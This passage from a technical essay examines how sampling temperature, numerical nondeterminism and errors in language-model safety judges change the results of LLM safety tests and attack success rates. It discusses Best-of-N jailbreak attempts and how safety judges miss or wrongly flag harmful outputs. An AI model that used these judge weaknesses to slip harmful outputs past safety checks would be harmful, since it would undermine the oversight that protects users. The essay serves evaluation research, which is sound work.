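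The average stays the same because the decrease on 20 requests offsets the increase on the other 80. But over 49 attempts, a request with a 10% chance of failure is almost as certain to fail at least once as one with a 60% chance. This change of temperature therefore alters verdicts based on pass^k or on the attack success rate at N, but not those based on the average pass rate. Larsen's rising share of mixed labels is also compatible with Broadwater's mostly stable averages, because mixed labels measure how far individual prompts are from always passing or always failing.

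Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt rose with temperature for at least one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Huang and colleagues' broader claim that settings can change the result of a safety test therefore still holds, although much of the increase they reported came from counting the best of many attempts.

It is less clear how far this applies to current models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Larsen leaves open whether models larger than 12 billion parameters are as unstable. Broadwater's results extend the evidence to a commercial model, GPT-4o, but newer models have long since replaced it.

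### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

The answers Larsen recorded at temperature 0 varied because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. A language model's logits come from very long sums, so a different order can shift them slightly. When the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

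*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even without random sampling, mainly because the batch size changes. Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, and it depends on how many people are using the service. When it changes, the software may divide sums differently, which changes the order of addition. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests gives the same results, but the answer looks random to a single user, who doesn't control the other requests. A common alternative explanation is that a graphics processor, or GPU, runs many additions in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. However, the company's researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each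 time.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the standard software took 26.

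*The Token Not Taken* (2026) adopts the same explanation, but batch size is not the only cause. Joshi and colleagues also list different GPU models, software updates and providers' unannounced changes to a model. Chouldechova and colleagues saw outputs vary even when top-k truncation kept only one token, possibly because they had split the model across several GPUs.

The number format matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied between batch sizes. The standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.03 to 0.08 points with FP16, which keeps more digits.

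Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem for commercial services either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API, outputs still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

A judge checking facts would probably accept both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, so a change in the text doesn't always change the verdict. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined verdicts directly by changing the batch size for three models under otherwise deterministic settings. The safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, and the label for ordinary ability changed in 0.14%. When people reviewed 63 apparent changes in behaviour, they confirmed only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as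 a different response. If the same share of the 0.51% were genuine, batch size would change about one safety verdict in 700.

Such a rate is negligible compared with the effects of temperature, but the effect on scores can be larger. According to Joshi and colleagues, Atil and colleagues found that accuracy at temperature 0 sometimes varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test. Small numerical differences are more likely to matter in long answers, because any near-tie between possible next tokens can change the rest of the text.

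For a served model at temperature 0, then, a prompt's failure probability is the share of server conditions under which its output fails. A tester who sends a prompt 1,000 times to an otherwise idle server may get the same answer every time and learn nothing about how the model answers when the server is busy. The runs share a hidden condition, the server's load, so the tester has to vary it as well as repeat the prompt.

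### Whether the settings belong to the system

One response is to treat the settings as part of the system, so that a verdict holds only for the settings tested. This is reasonable when the operator controls the settings. A bank that runs its assistant at temperature 0.3 has little reason to care how the model behaves at temperature 2, and a test at 2 could fail a system that no customer will use. But the bank must repeat the test if it changes the temperature.

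Requiring a new test after every change that alters some text would be excessive, because even changes in server load do that. Joshi and colleagues propose a more useful standard, distributional reproducibility, under which the same configuration should keep producing the same outcomes with the same frequencies, even when individual outputs differ. This is enough for every rule based on probabilities. The universal rule requires more, because its verdict changes if a numerical difference makes one new rejected output possible.

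Others would want a verdict to cover every setting that users can choose. If an interface lets users set the temperature, an attacker can choose it along with the prompt, as Huang and colleagues did. Worst-prompt acceptance then becomes the lowest acceptance probability over all permitted combinations of prompt and settings.

Such a verdict requires many outputs. Showing 99% acceptance on one prompt takes 299 clean outputs at one setting, 14,651 across 49 settings, and about 1.5 million across 49 settings and 100 prompts. The result would still cover only those 49 settings, and a failure can appear between two tested values, as the jump near temperature 1.5 in the earlier example shows.

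The right view depends on who controls the settings. For an application with fixed settings, tests at those settings are enough. A provider that offers a choice should test the whole range, and can reduce the work by narrowing it, for example by capping the temperature at 1. If people can download the model, its developer can still publish results for several settings but cannot limit users to them. Users can also retrain the model or remove its filters.

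On either view, testing only with greedy decoding is a mistake if users receive sampled outputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare failures, and the earlier comparison of greedy decoding with 10,000 samples supports them. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a failure. With the opening "Sure", for example, it turns a 40% chance of harm into a certainty.

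Joshi and colleagues go further and oppose making deterministic output the default when models are in use. They point out that some methods improve a model's reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, which greedy decoding makes impossible. This is a good objection to using greedy decoding everywhere, but a weaker one to Thinking Machines Lab's software, which removes the effect of batch size. Sampled answers then also become repeatable for a given seed, and different seeds still produce different answers.

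If an operator fixes both the seed and the order of addition, the system always gives the same output to the same prompt. Each prompt then has a failure probability of 0 or 1, so one run is enough for a verdict if the judge is reliable. Resending a refused request also becomes pointless, because the system will refuse it again.

This does not make failures rarer on average. If many prompts each had a 1% chance of failure before, about one in a hundred will now fail every time. Joshi and colleagues note that anyone who finds such a prompt can reproduce the harmful output reliably. An attacker can also reword a refused request and get a new output, so the operator has protected the system only against repeats of the same prompt.

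*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a compromise for operators who want varied answers at high temperatures. The system checks whether the model's greedy answer begins as a refusal. If it does, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the system starts again with ordinary sampling. In the example with the rare failing token, this reduces the failure probability to zero at every temperature, apart from numerical effects, if the accepted token begins a refusal. It doesn't help in the "Sure" example, because the greedy answer begins by complying, so the user still has a 40% chance of a harmful answer at temperature 1.

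## How the judge's own errors change the verdict

All the rules so far assume that the judge J is right and gives the same output the same verdict every time. Some automatic judges meet at least the second condition. *Exact on Paper* (2026) rescored 10,140 benchmark answers and reran 421 generated programs, and no grades changed. But no simple program can recognise every harmful or unhelpful answer, so testers often use a second language model as J. That model can misread an output. Because it also samples its text, it can accept an output on one run and reject it on the next.

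### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of its outputs. The judge flags 90% of the failures, but also 1% of the good outputs. The table shows what happens to 100,000 outputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge reports a failure rate of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the outputs it flags are real failures. The usual 95% interval, from 1.03% to 1.15%, does not contain the true rate.

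This judge is right about 99% of outputs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language-model judges can approach human-level agreement, but when failures are rare, high overall agreement doesn't show that a judge can detect them. A judge that accepted every output would be right 99.9% of the time. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting agreement separately for each class of output, which would show that such a judge misses every failure.

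*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model confirmed only 6% of them. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 marked real failures. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the company's products had not become less accurate.

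Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four language models' judgments with human labels of human-rights violations. Three models missed more real violations than they flagged false ones, and one missed about fourteen for every false flag under one prompt. These ratios depend partly on how many violations the test contains, so they don't show how the judges would do on ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer.

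### Effects on each rule

The same false-alarm rate distorts the verdict more under some rules than under others. Suppose a system never fails, but the judge wrongly flags each output with an independent probability of 1%.

| Quantity | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0% | 1% |
| All ten attempts accepted | 100% | 90% |
| At least one failure in 100 attempts | 0% | 63% |
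| At least one failure in 1,000 attempts | 0% | 99.996% |

With enough attempts, the attack success rate at N therefore approaches 100% even for a perfectly safe system. If the false alarms instead cluster, so that the judge always misreads the refusals to one request in 100, the reported success rate stays at 1% for any number of attempts, but the worst-prompt rule now gives an acceptance probability of zero.

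Missed failures do the most harm when the judge is used as an output filter. If the judge misses a tenth of failures, a system that failed once in 1,000 outputs still delivers a failure about once in 10,000, so the universal verdict is False again. Redrawing rejected outputs can make this worse. At the same miss rate, if 99% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, a filter that redraws until it accepts an answer delivers a harmful one 91% of the time, compared with 10% for a filter that returns a fallback after the first rejection.

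### Verdicts that vary on the same output

In Larsen's refusal tests, the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same problem in aisev, the open-source safety evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026). Aisev didn't set a temperature or seed for its judge, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some items disagreed up to about half the time.

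Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these changes but did not end them. One or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts, even when truncation left only the most probable token. Tamba's items were borderline, so these figures don't show how often verdicts change on ordinary outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so this remedy is unavailable for them.

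Other tests found smaller but noticeable effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports rates of 2% to 9% for frontier models. These changes can shift the overall score. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, one judge graded the same 100 replies four times at temperature 0 and accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times and reporting the share of items whose verdict ever changes.

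In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". They tested four attack methods on five open models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier as judges. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge at temperature 0, the number of verdicts made no difference, so the drop came from the judge's randomness.

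Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered attack success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop was from 86% to 32%, for one attack when all ten verdicts had to agree. The paper's summary describes the 54 points as inflation of the single-attempt rate, which contradicts its detailed results. The precision of these figures is also unclear, because the paper says its evaluation set has ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

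A lower success rate under this rule does not prove that the excluded attacks were harmless. If the judge flags a harmful output 90% of the time, all ten verdicts agree only 35% of the time. The table compares ways of combining three verdicts when the true failure rate is 0.1%, as in the example, assuming that the judge's errors are independent from run to run.

| Rule for flagging an output | Failures caught | Good outputs flagged | Reported failure rate | Flags that are real |
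|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 77% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 99.9% |

A majority vote reduces both false alarms and missed failures. Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all false alarms but misses more failures. Neither helps if the judge makes the same mistake on an output every time.

MagicSchool began counting a flag only when the judge raised it in every run, with up to five runs per judge. Flags on its test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were real. But Rohlfs and colleagues also changed some of the judge models and told many judges to flag only clear or pervasive failures, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the repeated runs.

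### Outputs produced by attacks

The assumption of independent errors looks doubtful for attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models received 100 harmful requests, either directly or through one of four attack methods. The researchers then tested four published safety judges on a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time.

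Many judges did little better than guessing. One classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B but reached 58% on direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for flagging an output did not solve the problem. One judge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

To save labelling effort, the researchers gave people only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily, so these results do not show that the judges are near chance on all outputs. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the flagged outputs harmless and 1,437 harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed. So 78% of the flags were wrong, but the data do not show how many harmful outputs the flagging judge missed.

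An attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts and stops at the first flag gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag an output. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack of this kind, fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being correct, ten flags give a 92% chance of at least one real success.

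Asking several judges is less useful than it seems, because they share errors. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

### Recovering the true rate

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, a simple correction recovers the true failure rate f. Let c be the share of real failures that the judge flags and w the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

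observed rate = c × f + w × (1 − f),

and solving for f gives

f = (observed rate − w) / (c − w).

In the first example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating c and w from a calibration set of outputs that have both human labels and the judge's verdicts.

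When failures are rare, a small error in w can be larger than the failure rate itself. If people label 1,000 good outputs, the standard error of w is about 0.31 percentage points, three times the failure rate the tester wants to measure.

| Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.44% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 1.3% | −0.24% |

A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the judge. For n judged outputs, m₀ labelled good outputs and m₁ labelled failures, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

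[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × w(1 − w)/m₀ + f² × c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − w)²,

where p is the observed rate. With 100,000 judged outputs, 1,000 labelled good outputs and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval in the example runs from zero to about 0.8%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from w, so judging more outputs would barely narrow the interval. If the true failure rate were 20%, the same labels would give a useful interval of about 18.5% to 21.5%.

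Human labels alone can be more informative than a corrected judge. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 labelled random outputs. With this judge, estimating w precisely enough would take about 1.25 million. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, assuming a large calibration set and unlimited judged outputs:

f(1 − f) × (c − w)² > (1 − f) × w(1 − w) + f × c(1 − c).

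At a failure rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, w has to be below about 0.07%. None of the seven judges tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. To show that the failure rate is below a limit t, the tester calculates the failure rate the judge would report if the true rate were t, which is w + (c − w) × t. The tester then lowers this value to allow for uncertainty in the sample and in the judge's error rates. The system passes if the failure rate the judge reports is below the lowered value.

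With the labels above, the observed rate of 1.09% passes at a limit of 1% because it is below the cutoff of 1.37%. It does not pass at a limit of 0.5%, where the cutoff is 0.93%, even though the true rate is only 0.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the normal approximation used in the calculation may be imprecise for rare failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many automatic ones, but it restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which can reduce the noise if the range is right.

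The correction also requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the tested system as on the calibration set. Suppose w is 1% on the calibration set but 3% on a new system that writes in an unusual style. If the new system also fails 0.1% of the time, its corrected failure rate will be 2.3%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that for one judge of biology answers, c − w was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, the result was a confident but wrong verdict on which model was more accurate. In simulations, the corrected comparison could be further from the truth than the raw one. Labelling each model's own outputs avoids this problem but requires more labels.

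### Human review of flagged outputs

A tester can remove the false alarms by having people check every flagged output. In the first example, this means 1,089 reviews, which take about 18 hours at one minute each, compared with 1,667 hours for all 100,000 outputs. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 failures, which shows that at least 0.09% of the outputs failed.

The ten missed failures remain among the 98,911 accepted outputs. A check of 1,000 random accepted outputs would find none of them about 90% of the time. If the check finds no failures, up to 0.3% of the accepted outputs could still be failures by the zero-failure bound, which would put the total failure rate at up to 0.39%.

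If the tester knows the catch rate c, dividing the confirmed rate by c gives a much more precise estimate, because the uncertain false-alarm rate no longer enters the calculation. With c estimated from 100 known failures, the 95% interval is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. But the known failures have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 failures in a set the company had written to be unambiguous. A tester who used that catch rate would assume that the judges also catch every subtle failure, though the set contained none.

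Reviewers also make mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues rechecked 90 of their hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If reviewers misjudged 5% of the flagged outputs in the example, they would confirm about 135 failures instead of 90, because they would see far more false alarms than real failures. A second, independent review of the confirmed cases would remove most of the false alarms.
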